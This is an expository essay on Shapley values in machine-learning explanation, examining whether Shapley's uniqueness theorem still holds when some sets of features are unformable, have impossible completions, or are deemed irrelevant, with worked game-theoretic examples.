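# Shapley values for explanation when some sets of features must be excluded

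## Coalitions, value functions and Shapley's axioms

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can obtain by acting together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*, where he showed that exactly one such rule satisfies three axioms. Others have since used it to divide costs and to measure the power of parties in a parliament.

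More recently, computer scientists have applied the rule to machine learning models. A model takes a list of features, such as an applicant's age and income, and returns a number. The Shapley value divides the credit for that number among the features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method of this kind, and defended it by appeal to the uniqueness theorem. That theorem assumes that every subset of the players has a worth. This assumption is doubtful for features, because some sets of feature values cannot occur together, some can be evaluated only on impossible inputs, and some, according to one argument, have no bearing on the prediction. Whether the theorem still gives a unique division without these sets depends on which steps of its proof use them.

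### A game and its coalitions

A cooperative game has a finite set N of n players. Any subset S of N is a coalition, including the empty set ∅ and the "grand coalition" N itself. A value function v, which older work calls the characteristic function, gives each coalition a number v(S), its worth. By convention, v(∅) = 0. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up for work. There are 2ⁿ coalitions, so v has eight values for three employees and more than a million for twenty.

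The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in worth when i joins. If players join one at a time and each is paid their marginal contribution, the payments depend on the order in which they join. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* illustrate this with a buying group that gets a discount for large orders, where the early members bear the setup cost and the later ones get the benefit. Shapley removes this dependence by averaging each player's marginal contribution over all joining orders.

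The same notes give an example of a game with three players. Each player alone is worth 0. The pairs are worth v({1,2}) = 90, v({1,3}) = 80 and v({2,3}) = 70, and all three together are worth 120. The players can join in six different orders.

| Joining order | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
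| 2, 3, 1 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| Average | 45 | 40 | 35 |

In the first row player 1 enters an empty room and adds nothing, player 2 raises the worth from 0 to 90, and player 3 raises it from 90 to 120. In symbols, write P(π, i) for the set of players who come before i in the joining order π. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) · Σ_π [ v(P(π, i) ∪ {i}) − v(P(π, i)) ],

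where the sum runs over all n! joining orders. Many orders repeat the same marginal contribution, since only the set of earlier players matters and not their sequence. If S is that set, its members can arrange themselves in |S|! ways before i, and the remaining players in (n − |S| − 1)! ways after i. Collecting the repeats gives the second form:

φᵢ(v) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

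where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. For player 1 the weights are 2/6 for ∅, 1/6 for {2}, 1/6 for {3} and 2/6 for {2,3}. The sum is (2/6)·0 + (1/6)·90 + (1/6)·80 + (2/6)·50 = 45, as before.

In *Feature Attribution*, Acharya and de Raaij (2026) explain why the weights are uneven. When players join in random order, the coalition a player joins is equally likely to have any size from 0 to n − 1. A plain average over coalitions would instead give nearly all the weight to coalitions of about half the players.

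Every weight in the formula is nonzero, so the worth of each nonempty coalition affects every player's share, including the shares of players outside it. In the example, raising v({2,3}) from 70 to 76 lowers player 1's share from 45 to 43 and raises the shares of players 2 and 3 by 1 each.

### The four axioms

Modern presentations usually state four conditions on a rule φ that assigns shares to the players of a game.

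- Efficiency: the shares add up to the worth of the grand coalition. Σᵢ φᵢ(v) = v(N).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same share. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S ⊆ N \ {i, j}, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Null player: a player who never changes the worth of any coalition receives nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S ⊆ N \ {i}, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
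- Additivity: if two games have the same players, a player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the two. φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w), where (v + w)(S) = v(S) + w(S).

*The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) sets out Shapley's original version, which has only three axioms because one covers both efficiency and null players. A coalition D is a carrier if v(S) = v(S ∩ D) for every S, so that players outside D make no difference. Shapley's carrier axiom requires the members of any carrier to divide v(D) exactly among themselves. The grand coalition is always a carrier, which gives efficiency. A carrier with a null player added is still a carrier, so that player's share must be zero. Shapley also worded the symmetry axiom differently, requiring the shares to follow the labels when the players are relabelled by any permutation. Interchangeable players must then receive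 equal shares, since swapping their names leaves the game unchanged. The axiom applies only if the rule also covers the relabelled game, which is automatic when every subset has a worth.

The averaging formula meets all four conditions. Each row of the table satisfies efficiency on its own, because when the marginal contributions in one joining order are added, the intermediate coalition values cancel and leave v(N) − v(∅). The other three conditions follow directly from the subset formula.

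Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the Shapley value is no longer the only solution if symmetry, null player or additivity is dropped. Without symmetry, each player could receive its marginal contribution in a single fixed joining order, and without the null player condition, v(N) could be split equally. Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend. According to the notes in *The Shapley value*, it is reasonable when v is an expected payoff, or when v + w is the joint cost of two separate services, but there is less reason for it when combining two games could change how the players behave.

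### Why only one rule fits

The proof uses unanimity games. For any nonempty coalition T, the unanimity game u_T assigns worth 1 to every coalition that contains T and worth 0 to every other coalition. With three players there are seven such games. The game for T = {1,2} assigns 1 to {1,2} and {1,2,3}, and 0 to the rest.

The first step is to split v into unanimity games, v = Σ_T c_T · u_T. The coefficients are

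c_T = Σ_{S ⊆ T} (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · v(S).

*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) discusses these numbers under their usual name, Harsanyi dividends. The dividend of a coalition T is the value of T minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions within it. In the worked game, the single players have dividend 0 and the pairs have 90, 80 and 70. The grand coalition has 120 − 90 − 80 − 70 = −120, which is negative because the pairs' dividends sum to 240, more than the grand coalition's value of 120.

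Only one such split exists. There are 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games, one for each nonempty coalition, and none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equaled zero on every coalition. Take a smallest T with a nonzero weight and evaluate the sum on T. Every other game with a nonzero weight has value 0 on T, so the sum equals the weight of T, which is not zero.

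This step needs a worth for every subset, because the coefficient c_T depends on the worth of every coalition inside T, and the grand coalition contains them all. Without v({2,3}), we cannot compute two of the example's seven coefficients, those of {2,3} and {1,2,3}.

The second step finds the players' shares for each piece c · u_T separately. A player outside T never changes the worth of any coalition, so by the null player axiom that player receives 0. Any two members i and j of T are interchangeable, because a coalition that contains only one of them lacks part of T and is worth 0. By symmetry, all members of T receive the same share. By efficiency, the shares add up to c, so each member of T receives c/|T|.

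At this step, the proof relies on exchanging players freely. Narahari writes that "relabeling can be freely done", which is true when all subsets are available. The symmetry axiom compares S ∪ {i} with S ∪ {j} for every S that contains neither player, so both sets must be coalitions with a worth. The null player axiom compares every S without i to S ∪ {i}, so these sets must also have a worth. Efficiency requires only that the grand coalition have a worth, once v(∅) is fixed at zero.

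The last step adds the pieces up. Additivity gives

φᵢ(v) = Σ_{T ∋ i} c_T / |T|,

where the sum runs over the coalitions T that contain i. For player 1 this is 90/2 + 80/2 − 120/3 = 45, in agreement with the table. Since the axioms have fixed every term, no second rule can satisfy them.

Additivity relates the share in v to shares in unanimity games, so the rule has to cover those games too, even when only v is of interest. Whether the axioms determine a unique rule depends on the class of games it covers. Pradeep Dubey's 1975 paper *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* examines smaller classes. For the monotonic "simple" games, where every coalition is worth 0 or 1 and adding members never lowers that worth, Shapley's axioms do not pick out one value, although a variant of one axiom restores uniqueness.

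Shapley's uniqueness theorem imposes the axioms on all games. In *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, Neyman (1989) proved that for a given game v it is enough to impose them on a far smaller class, the games built from v by adding and subtracting its subgames, in which only some of the players count. This largely answers the objection that a theorem about all games is irrelevant to a SHAP user, who has only one game when explaining a single prediction. But the subgames take their worths from v, so Neyman's version still starts from a value function on every coalition.

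### From a prediction to a game

SHAP treats each prediction as a separate game. Let f be the model and x the input whose prediction f(x) needs explaining. The players are the features, and a coalition S is a set of features whose values in x are treated as known. The worth of all the features together is the prediction, v(N) = f(x). The worth of no features is a baseline, which Lundberg and Lee take to be the average prediction, the best guess for someone who knows nothing about x. This baseline is rarely zero, so efficiency becomes Σᵢ φᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅), meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

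Suppose a bank's model sets credit limits from income, years at the current address and existing debt. The average limit is 200, and one applicant gets 320. If each coalition's worth exceeds 200 by its worth in the three-player game, income receives 45, years at the address 40 and debt 35, which add up to the difference of 120.

Lundberg and Lee base their uniqueness theorem on different axioms from the four above. Their "local accuracy" is efficiency. "Missingness" gives zero to any feature that is absent from the original input. "Consistency" says that if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions all rise or stay the same, its share must not fall. They take the core of the result from H. P. Young, who characterised the Shapley value without additivity in 1985, and they say that his symmetry condition is redundant in their setting. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley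 explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) disproves that claim with a counterexample. A fixed joining order also shows that symmetry is needed. If each feature present in the input receives its marginal contribution in that order, and absent features receive nothing, the rule satisfies all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties but is not the Shapley value. Van Batenburg proves that the theorem holds once symmetry is added as a fourth condition. This route to SHAP therefore also needs players that can be exchanged.

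A larger gap between the theorem and its use here is that the model does not supply a worth for every coalition. In the bank example, the model produced the 320, and averaging its outputs over past applicants produced the 200. We have not yet said how to obtain the worth of 290 for income and address together, because the model cannot run on only two of its three entries. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs, and Chen and colleagues write that machine learning models "are not coalitional games by default". Someone has to define v(S) for proper subsets, for instance by filling the gaps with fixed reference values, averaging over other cases, or retraining the model without the missing features.

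Shapley did not face this decision because he assumed, following earlier theory, that a game is adequately represented by its characteristic function v. His axioms start from v and, as Il Idrissi and colleagues stress, constrain only how a rule combines the worths into shares, not how the worths are obtained. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the uniqueness result loses its force as an argument for any one method, since each way of building v from the same model yields its own "unique" Shapley value. They add that the axioms hold for v but need not hold for f, so a feature that the model never uses can fail to be a null player in v and can then receive a share of the credit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also trace much of the disagreement between Shapley-based methods to the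 choice of value function.

Sundararajan and Najmi test their points on a diabetes data set with ten features, which form 1,024 coalitions. For any one patient, the model's prediction fixes the worth of the full set, but the other 1,023 worths depend on the analyst's rule for absent features.

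## Three senses in which a set of features can be excluded

Whichever rule the analyst picks, all 1,023 of those worths then go into the average. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, object that some of them should not. They argue that Shapley values can give misleading rankings of features, and they trace the fault to a difference between games and explanations. Game theory accepts all coalitions, but in explanation "some sets of features should not be considered". They do not list the sets or say what disqualifies them. Step by step, the argument is:

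1. Shapley's theorem concerns games in which every coalition has a worth.
2. Explanation rules out some sets of features.
3. SHAP and similar methods count those sets anyway.
4. Therefore, Shapley's axioms do not justify the scores.

Premise 1 is sound. Hellman and Peretz (2018), in *Values for cooperative games over graphs and games with inadmissible coalitions*, list three assumptions behind the picture of players entering a room in random order: any subset of players may form, nobody leaves, and players enter one at a time. They then drop the first assumption and study games in which v is defined only for "admissible" coalitions. In such games, Shapley's axioms often permit several rules, and sometimes none. Premise 3 is also sound, since every coalition has a nonzero weight in the Shapley formula. The difficulty is in premise 2, because "rules out" can mean at least three things, and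 only one of them clearly leaves a set without a worth.

### Two readings of the conclusion

If the conclusion means that Shapley's theorem does not apply to explanations, it conflicts with premise 3. To count a set, a method must give it a number, and once every set has a number there is a complete game. The theorem applies to that game, and the SHAP scores are the only division of it that satisfies the axioms. The theorem would not apply if the sets in premise 2 had no worth, because the proof could not then split v into unanimity games.

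Alternatively, the theorem applies, but to the wrong game. The scores divide v correctly, but some of the worths in v do not belong in an explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that one model yields many games, so a critic can reasonably object that someone has chosen a bad one. The critic must then argue for a better v without help from the axioms.

If worths are missing, the rule for dividing them has to change, for instance by averaging over fewer joining orders. Shapley's formula can stay if the worths are there but wrong, though v then has to change. Marques-Silva and Huang seem to have moved towards changing v. In 2023 they called Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed", but in *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argued that explanation can keep Shapley values if SHAP scores are redefined.

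### Sets that cannot be formed

Some sets cannot be formed because their members cannot be present while the other players are absent. Hellman and Peretz consider players along a supply route, where a newcomer can join a coalition only if connected to one of its members. Suppose the three players of the earlier worked example stand in a line, 1–2–3. Players 1 and 3 cannot cooperate without player 2, so v({1,3}) = 80 must be removed. Hellman and Peretz do not replace it, because in their model disconnected coalitions are "simply impossible". Roger Myerson's 1977 model of games on graphs instead gives a disconnected coalition the sum of the worths of its connected pieces, here 0 + 0 = 0. Every coalition in Myerson's game therefore has a worth, so Shapley's theorem applies to it, and the theorem fails only when a removed worth is not replaced.

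A feature should count as present when its value is recorded, so a set of features is unformable if no one could record the features in it and leave the rest blank. If a set were instead unformable whenever the model could not run on it alone, almost every set would be unformable and the category would be useless.

One-hot encoding produces sets that fail this test. It replaces a categorical feature, such as marital status, with a yes/no column for each option, and exactly one column is "yes". All the columns come from one answer, so a person can't fill in "married" and leave "divorced" blank. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) therefore treats one-hot encoding as a natural source of games with grouped players.

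Some methods skip disconnected sets to save computation, not because the sets are impossible. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) applies Myerson's idea to text. It treats the words of a sentence as players connected in a line and evaluates only runs of neighbouring words. The reasoning is that "not" changes the effect of "heartwarming" by about the same amount whether or not the input also includes the "It" at the start of the sentence. A program could still compute the worth of any skipped set by hiding the other words and running the classifier.

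### Sets whose completion is impossible

Other sets of features can be recorded on their own, but filling in the missing features can produce impossible inputs. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) gives an example with two features, gender and pregnancy, and the constraint that only women can be pregnant. A clinic could record a positive pregnancy test and leave gender blank. If the analyst then fills in gender from a randomly chosen patient, some of the resulting inputs will describe pregnant men.

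The classifier in this example outputs 1 if the patient is female or pregnant, so it also outputs 1 for a pregnant man. The coalition {pregnant} therefore has a worth, v({pregnant}) = 1, which satisfies premise 1. Including impossible inputs does no harm here, because every real pregnant patient also gets a 1. In other cases it could make the worth meaningless, since a model's outputs far from its training data may be arbitrary.

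The set {pregnant} is valid even though the hybrid input, a pregnant man, is impossible. If the analyst fills in gender only from women's records, {pregnant} stays in the game and no pregnant men are generated. Impossible inputs are therefore grounds for objecting to a way of filling in missing values, which is a weaker claim than premise 2.

Impossibility is also a matter of degree. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, collect examples of hybrid inputs. Some are logically impossible, such as a person with no children whose first child is male. Others are only very unlikely, such as a defendant with the youngest age and the most prior arrests in the data. Mase and colleagues point out that there is no reliable way to draw an exact line between possible and impossible inputs. Anyone who excluded sets on this ground would have to choose where to draw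 it, and the scores could depend on that choice.

### Sets with no bearing on the prediction

Marques-Silva and Huang's own example has neither of these problems. It is a decision tree with four yes/no features, and all 16 combinations can occur. In the case to explain, every feature is 0 and the tree outputs 0. The worth of a set is the average output over all inputs that agree with the case on that set. Four inputs agree with it on features 1 and 4, and the tree outputs 1 for two of them, so v({1,4}) = 1/2. The worth of every other set is calculated the same way.

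Marques-Silva and Huang question how such a worth relates to the prediction. If features 2, 3 and 4 keep their values, the output must be 0, whatever the value of feature 1. The set {2,3,4} is the only one that guarantees this output without including an unnecessary feature. They conclude that feature 1 is "absolutely unimportant for the prediction", yet the Shapley formula counts {1,4} and the other sets that contain feature 1.

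This is a claim about what an explanation ought to count. Looking for gaps in v or impossible rows in a table would not reveal it, and someone who wants to know how feature 1 shifts the average output may reasonably reject it. Since the game is complete and the theorem applies, the conclusion can only mean in this example that v is the wrong game. That conclusion needs a further premise about the purpose of explanation.

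### Cases on the borderline

Sets that split a group of one-hot columns can be classed either as unformable or as having impossible completions. A computer, unlike a clerk with a form, can hold "married" at 1 and copy the "divorced" column from another applicant, which produces someone both married and divorced. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) take the second view in *RelShap*. They treat the rule that only one column can be 1 as a constraint on inputs, like the rule that a 35-year-old cannot have the life stage "older".

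Their treatment of age also shows that a constraint doesn't have to remove any sets. If age determines life stage, then {age} and {age, life stage} allow the same completions. Lee and colleagues call the two sets equivalent and give them the same worth, but keep both in the Shapley formula.

A model of a category has no output for a code with two 1s, since no category corresponds to it. Amoukou, Brunel and Salaun (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, extend the encoded model by setting its output to 0 on all such codes. The encoded model then has an output for every combination of column values, but the zeros are a convention and do not come from the original model. Even with this extension, the scores of the separate columns do not in general add up to the score of the category.

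Without such a convention, an impossible completion can leave a set's worth undefined. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that rarely checks women's credit and rejects every applicant it has not checked. The paper's model predicts the chance of a loan from gender, credit and whether the applicant failed a credit check. Only people with bad credit can fail the check, so the model has no output for an applicant with good credit who failed it.

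Urbaniak and colleagues apply Causal SHAP, a variant that fills in absent features by simulating interventions in a causal model. Alice and Bob both have bad credit, but only Bob has failed a check. To value the coalition {failed check} for Bob, the method holds his failed check fixed and draws his credit from the whole population. Half the draws pair the failed check with good credit, a combination for which the model has no output, so the coalition's worth is undefined. For Alice, the same coalition has a defined worth, 0.270, because not failing a check is compatible with either kind of credit. Two of Bob's eight coalitions have an undefined worth, and every score depends on every coalition, so he has no scores.

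So the same set, with the same model and method, is admissible for one applicant and missing for another. A neural network trained on the same data would have returned some number for good credit and a failed check, so Bob would have received three scores with no sign that anything was wrong.

Constraints can also affect which sets are relevant to the prediction. In the pregnancy example, being female and being pregnant each guarantee the output 1. But since every pregnant patient is a woman, *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* calls the explanation by pregnancy "somehow redundant". A critic could therefore object to {pregnant} both because some of its completions are impossible and because it adds nothing to {female}. The second objection would still apply if the analyst used only women's records.

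### A model retrained on every subset

An analyst can avoid filling in values for missing features by training a separate model on each subset of the features. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, study games of this kind, where the worth of a set measures how well a model built on it performs. The model for {pregnant} takes only the pregnancy column, so no input describes a pregnant man. The model for {married} can likewise be trained on its single yes/no input. Every set can be formed and has a worth, so the theorem applies.

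However, ten features require 1,024 models, and the resulting scores describe all of these models together rather than the one whose prediction needed explaining. Mase and colleagues likewise distinguish the accuracy lost when a feature is left out of a model from the change in one prediction when the feature's value changes.

Retraining does not address the objection that some sets are irrelevant. Fryer and colleagues illustrate this objection with a taxi ride. Three passengers live along one route, the fares to their homes are 3, 7 and 10, and any group pays the fare of its farthest member. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. If the passengers represent features and the aim is to choose the best small model, the third feature alone achieves the full 10 and the other two add nothing. Those two get credit only from coalitions that lack the third. Fryer and colleagues suggest fixing such a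 dominant feature in place before computing the values, which would discard every coalition without it. They concede that an analyst who could already identify that feature might no longer need the Shapley value.

The same thing happens with fitted models. In one of their examples, the target is the sum of three independent features plus noise, and a fourth feature, Z, is the same sum with different noise. The worth of a set is the share of the target's variance that a regression on it explains. Z adds nothing once the other three are present, but it gets the highest score, 0.26 against 0.16 for each of the others. Its whole score comes from adding it to sets that lack at least one of the three.

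The ranking can be corrected without excluding those coalitions. Fryer and colleagues also tried SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to a model's prediction error, and it gave Z a score of 1 and each of the other features a score of 4. This supports the view that the problem lies in the game. But SAGE did not always help. In another simulation, one feature was useless alone but belonged to both of the best pairs, and SAGE still ranked it last, with a score of 4.6 against 5.8 and 5.9 for the other two.

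## What the axioms determine when some coalitions are missing

If nobody can record a set of features, or its worth is undefined, v has no value for that set. Shapley's proof then fails, but the axioms might still determine the shares, and Hellman and Peretz worked out when they do. Even when only one rule satisfies the axioms, it need not agree with Shapley's formula.

Their admissible coalitions, the ones that have a worth, can be any collection of sets that includes the empty set and the grand coalition. Explanations meet this condition because the baseline gives v(∅) and the model's output gives v(N). The examples below measure worth relative to the baseline, so v(∅) = 0.

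### The restated axioms

Efficiency and additivity carry over unchanged. The other two axioms need new wording, because Shapley's versions compare coalitions that may now be missing.

Player i is now null if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) whenever S and S ∪ {i} are both admissible. This requires fewer equalities than when every set is admissible, so the axiom can assign zero to more players.

Hellman and Peretz keep Shapley's original idea of symmetry, that relabelling the players should relabel their shares in the same way, but they allow only relabellings that turn every admissible coalition into an admissible one. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 stand in a line and only the coalition {1,3} is missing. Swapping players 1 and 3 is allowed because it leaves {1,3} unchanged and exchanges {1,2} with {2,3}. Players 1 and 2 cannot be swapped, because that would turn {2,3} into the missing coalition {1,3}.

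When some coalitions are missing, the null player axiom may require so many players' shares to be zero that the shares cannot add up to v(N). The symmetry axiom requires fewer equal shares, possibly too few to determine the division. Games with two or three players are enough to show both effects.

### Two inseparable features

Suppose a model has two features that encode the same answer, such as the "yes" and "no" columns for one question, and the pair is worth 10. Nobody can record one column and leave the other blank, so the only admissible coalitions are ∅ and {1,2}.

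To test whether feature 1 is null, we would compare ∅ with {1} and {2} with {1,2}. Each comparison involves a missing set, so neither can be made, and feature 1 is null by default. The same is true of feature 2. Both must therefore receive 0, but efficiency requires their shares to add up to 10, so no rule satisfies the axioms.

The same problem arises with more features. If income is a third feature that can be recorded separately, the admissible coalitions are ∅, {3}, {1,2} and {1,2,3}. Features 1 and 2 are still null in every game. In a game where features 1 and 2 together are worth 10 and income changes nothing, income is also null, so the shares again add up to 0 instead of 10.

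Hellman and Peretz prove that a rule satisfying all four axioms exists exactly when the admissible coalitions include a chain from ∅ to N, a sequence in which each coalition differs from the previous one by a single player. Inseparable features rule out such a chain because they would have to be added together in one step. If a group of one-hot columns cannot be split, no separate scores for the columns can satisfy all four axioms, but merging the columns into one feature would allow a score for the whole answer they encode.

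We can also build a rule from a chain by crediting the change in worth at each step to the player who moved. The intermediate worths cancel, so the credits add up to v(N). Null players receive nothing, because every step compares two admissible coalitions. Averaging the credits over the allowed relabellings makes the rule symmetric.

A player may leave during a chain as well as join, so a player can receive a negative value even when no coalition is worth less than an admissible coalition inside it. Hellman and Peretz give an example with five players and only one chain. Players 1, 2 and 3 join in turn, player 1 leaves, players 4 and 5 join, and player 1 returns. Only the coalitions along this chain are admissible. Suppose {1}, {1,2} and {2,3} are worth 0 and the other nonempty admissible coalitions are worth 1. When player 1 leaves {1,2,3}, the worth falls from 1 to 0, so player 1 receives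 −1, while players 3 and 4 receive 1 each. The axioms allow no other values, because there is only one chain.

To prevent this, Hellman and Peretz add a monotonicity axiom, which says that no share may be negative if v never falls when a coalition grows. A rule that also satisfies this axiom exists exactly when at least one joining order passes only through admissible coalitions.

### From the axioms to joining orders

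Shapley's proof used only the axioms, and the description of players entering a room came later as an interpretation. When some coalitions are missing, a version of that description follows from the axioms.

Take a nonempty admissible coalition T that player i could join, so that T ∪ {i} is also admissible. In the game that assigns worth 1 to these two coalitions and 0 to all others, player i is null. Whatever i gains from a unit of worth at T ∪ {i} must therefore cancel what i loses from a unit of worth at T. It follows that i's share is a weighted sum of marginal contributions,

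φᵢ(v) = Σ_T pᵢ(T) · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ],

where the sum runs over every T for which T and T ∪ {i} are both admissible. This step assumes that multiplying all worths by any real number multiplies all shares by the same number. Additivity guarantees this only for whole numbers and fractions. Hellman and Peretz show that the extra assumption does not affect whether a rule exists or whether it is unique.

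So far, the weights pᵢ(T) can be any numbers, but efficiency constrains them. Suppose one coalition T, neither empty nor the grand coalition, has worth 1 and all others have worth 0. Since v(N) = 0, the shares must add up to 0. Each player who could have been the last to join T gains the weight of that step, and each player who could join T next loses the weight of that step. The total weight of the steps into T must therefore equal the total weight of the steps out of it.

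The weights therefore form a flow from ∅ to N. The weights leaving ∅ sum to one, as do the weights entering N, and at every coalition in between, the total weight entering equals the total weight leaving. In Shapley's formula for three players, each step from ∅ to a single player has weight 1/3, each step from a single player to a pair that contains it has weight 1/6, and each step from a pair to N has weight 1/3.

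Monotonicity rules out negative weights, so we can split the flow into streams, each following one route from ∅ to N. Each route is a joining order, and the size of its stream is the order's probability. The rules that satisfy additivity, null player, efficiency and monotonicity are therefore exactly the weighted averages of marginal contributions over admissible joining orders. Under symmetry, two orders should also have equal weight if an allowed relabelling turns one into the other.

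When all coalitions are admissible, relabelling the features can turn any joining order into any other, so all orders have equal weight. This gives Shapley's formula. If some coalitions are missing, relabelling may connect only a few of the orders, and the axioms do not determine how to weight the rest.

### Three features on a path

The line 1–2–3 is the simplest case of this. The missing set {1,3} rules out the joining orders 1,3,2 and 3,1,2, which leaves four. Swapping players 1 and 3 turns 1,2,3 into 3,2,1 and 2,1,3 into 2,3,1, so the two orders in each pair have equal weight. Let p be the total weight of the orders that start at an end of the line. Then 1,2,3 and 3,2,1 have weight p/2 each, and 2,1,3 and 2,3,1 have weight (1 − p)/2 each. The axioms, including monotonicity, allow any p from 0 to 1.

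Now consider the unanimity game on {1,2}, which is worth 1 as soon as players 1 and 2 are both present. Player 2 completes the pair only in the order 1,2,3. In the other three orders player 1 completes it. The shares are therefore

(1 − p/2, p/2, 0).

If all four orders have equal weight, then p = 1/2 and the shares are (3/4, 1/4, 0). With p = 0 player 1 receives everything, and with p = 1 players 1 and 2 split the worth equally. Shapley's theorem gives an equal split because these two players are interchangeable in the full game, but here swapping them is not allowed. Without monotonicity, p = 4 also satisfies the four axioms, and player 1 then receives −1 and player 2 receives 2.

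The choice of p can reverse a ranking of features. In the earlier bank example, suppose the worth of {income, debt}, which was 80, is missing and the other worths stay the same. The shares are then 70 − 45p for income, 80p for years at the address and 50 − 35p for debt.

| Rule | Income | Years at address | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, with all coalitions | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| p = 0 | 70 | 0 | 50 |
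| p = 1/2 (four orders equally) | 47.5 | 40 | 32.5 |
| p = 1 | 25 | 80 | 15 |

With only one of eight worths missing, years at the address can be the most or the least important feature for the same model and prediction, depending on p. Giving all surviving orders equal weight is a natural choice, but it needs a reason beyond the axioms. Hellman and Peretz mention an earlier rule for political parties on a left–right spectrum, which gives the surviving orders equal weight on a line like this one. An additional axiom about unanimity games was needed to single out that rule.

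Bob, the loan applicant with two undefined coalitions, is in a similar position. Both of those coalitions contain his failed check but not his credit. The three orders in which credit joins before the failed check avoid them, so some rules satisfy the axioms. However, the only relabelling of his three features that preserves the list of admissible coalitions is the one that changes nothing. Symmetry therefore does not constrain the weights of the three orders, and the axioms do not give him a single set of scores.

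### Complete graphs and cycles

A line is one example of a graph, a set of points with links between some of them. Hellman and Peretz study games in which the players are the points of a connected graph and a coalition is admissible if links among its own members connect them all. They prove that the axioms give a unique rule only if the graph is a cycle, where the players form a ring, or a complete graph, where every two players are linked. In a complete graph every coalition is admissible, so the rule is the Shapley value.

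Their proof constructs two different rules for every other graph. Suppose first that no allowed relabelling exchanges some player x with some player y, such as an end and the middle of a line. Take the game in which every nonempty coalition is worth 1, so that whoever joins first receives everything. Player y receives nothing if we give weight only to orders that start with x and their relabelled versions, but receives something if we use orders that start with y instead.

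If all players can be exchanged and the graph is neither complete nor a cycle, it has a connected set of players whose removal leaves the others disconnected. The largest such set leaves out exactly two players, x and y, who are not linked. In the unanimity game on everyone except y, player x earns 1 if x joins last, or if y joins last and x joins just before y. Symmetry requires every player to join last equally often, but it does not determine how often an order ends with two unlinked players, so x's share can vary.

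When a sentence is treated as a line of words, this result would matter only if the worths of disconnected sets were actually missing. The axioms would then not determine the scores for any sentence of three or more words.

On a cycle with more than three players, the unique rule differs from Shapley's. An example is the unanimity game on {1,2,3} with four players in a ring. Player 2 is between players 1 and 3, so those two can both be present without player 2 only if player 4 connects them. Player 2 can therefore complete the set only by joining last, which by symmetry happens a quarter of the time. Player 2 receives 1/4 and players 1 and 3 receive 3/8 each, whereas Shapley's formula gives all three players 1/3 each.

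The axioms can also determine a unique value when the list of admissible coalitions does not come from a graph, even if almost all coalitions are missing. If only ∅, {1}, {1,2} and {1,2,3} are admissible, the players can join only in the order 1, 2, 3, and each receives its marginal contribution in that order.

### A hub that receives nothing

In some games the axioms fix the shares, but the result is hard to accept. One example is a majority game on a star graph, where a hub is linked to each of four outer players, who have no other links. A coalition is worth 1 if it has at least three of the five players. Since no two outer players can be together without the hub, the hub must join first or second. The third player to join always creates the majority, so the hub receives 0 and each outer player receives 1/4.

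The weighting of joining orders makes no difference here, because the hub is null under the restated axiom. The hub can join only the empty coalition or a single outer player, and neither produces a majority. The same is true in any star with at least three outer players.

Hellman and Peretz concede that this may seem surprising, since the hub could be a market maker through whom everyone else has to trade. They explain that when every coalition is admissible, the average gain when a player joins equals the average loss when that player leaves. In a star, however, the hub cannot leave a coalition of three or more, because the remaining players would be disconnected. The value determined by the axioms therefore does not reflect the loss that the hub's departure would cause.

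The middle player of a three-player line can lose out in the same way. In the game that is worth 1 when all three players are present and 0 otherwise, players 1 and 3 cannot earn anything without player 2. But player 2 is null because {1,3} is missing and cannot be compared with the grand coalition, so players 1 and 3 receive 1/2 each.

The restated null player axiom can therefore hide the importance of a feature that others depend on. Bob's credit must join a coalition before his failed check does. If credit changed his prediction only when the failed check was already known, every comparison that could show this would be missing, and credit would receive a score of zero.

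*The value in games with restricted cooperation* (Calvo and Gutiérrez-López, 2015) raises a similar objection to averaging over the surviving orders. In one example, the players are an expert and two apprentices. The expert is worth 1 alone, 3 with one apprentice and 4 with both, while the apprentices are worth nothing without the expert. The Shapley value gives the expert 8/3 and each apprentice 2/3. A regulator then bans all coalitions without the expert. The expert must now join first, and averaging over the two surviving orders gives the expert 1 and each apprentice 3/2.

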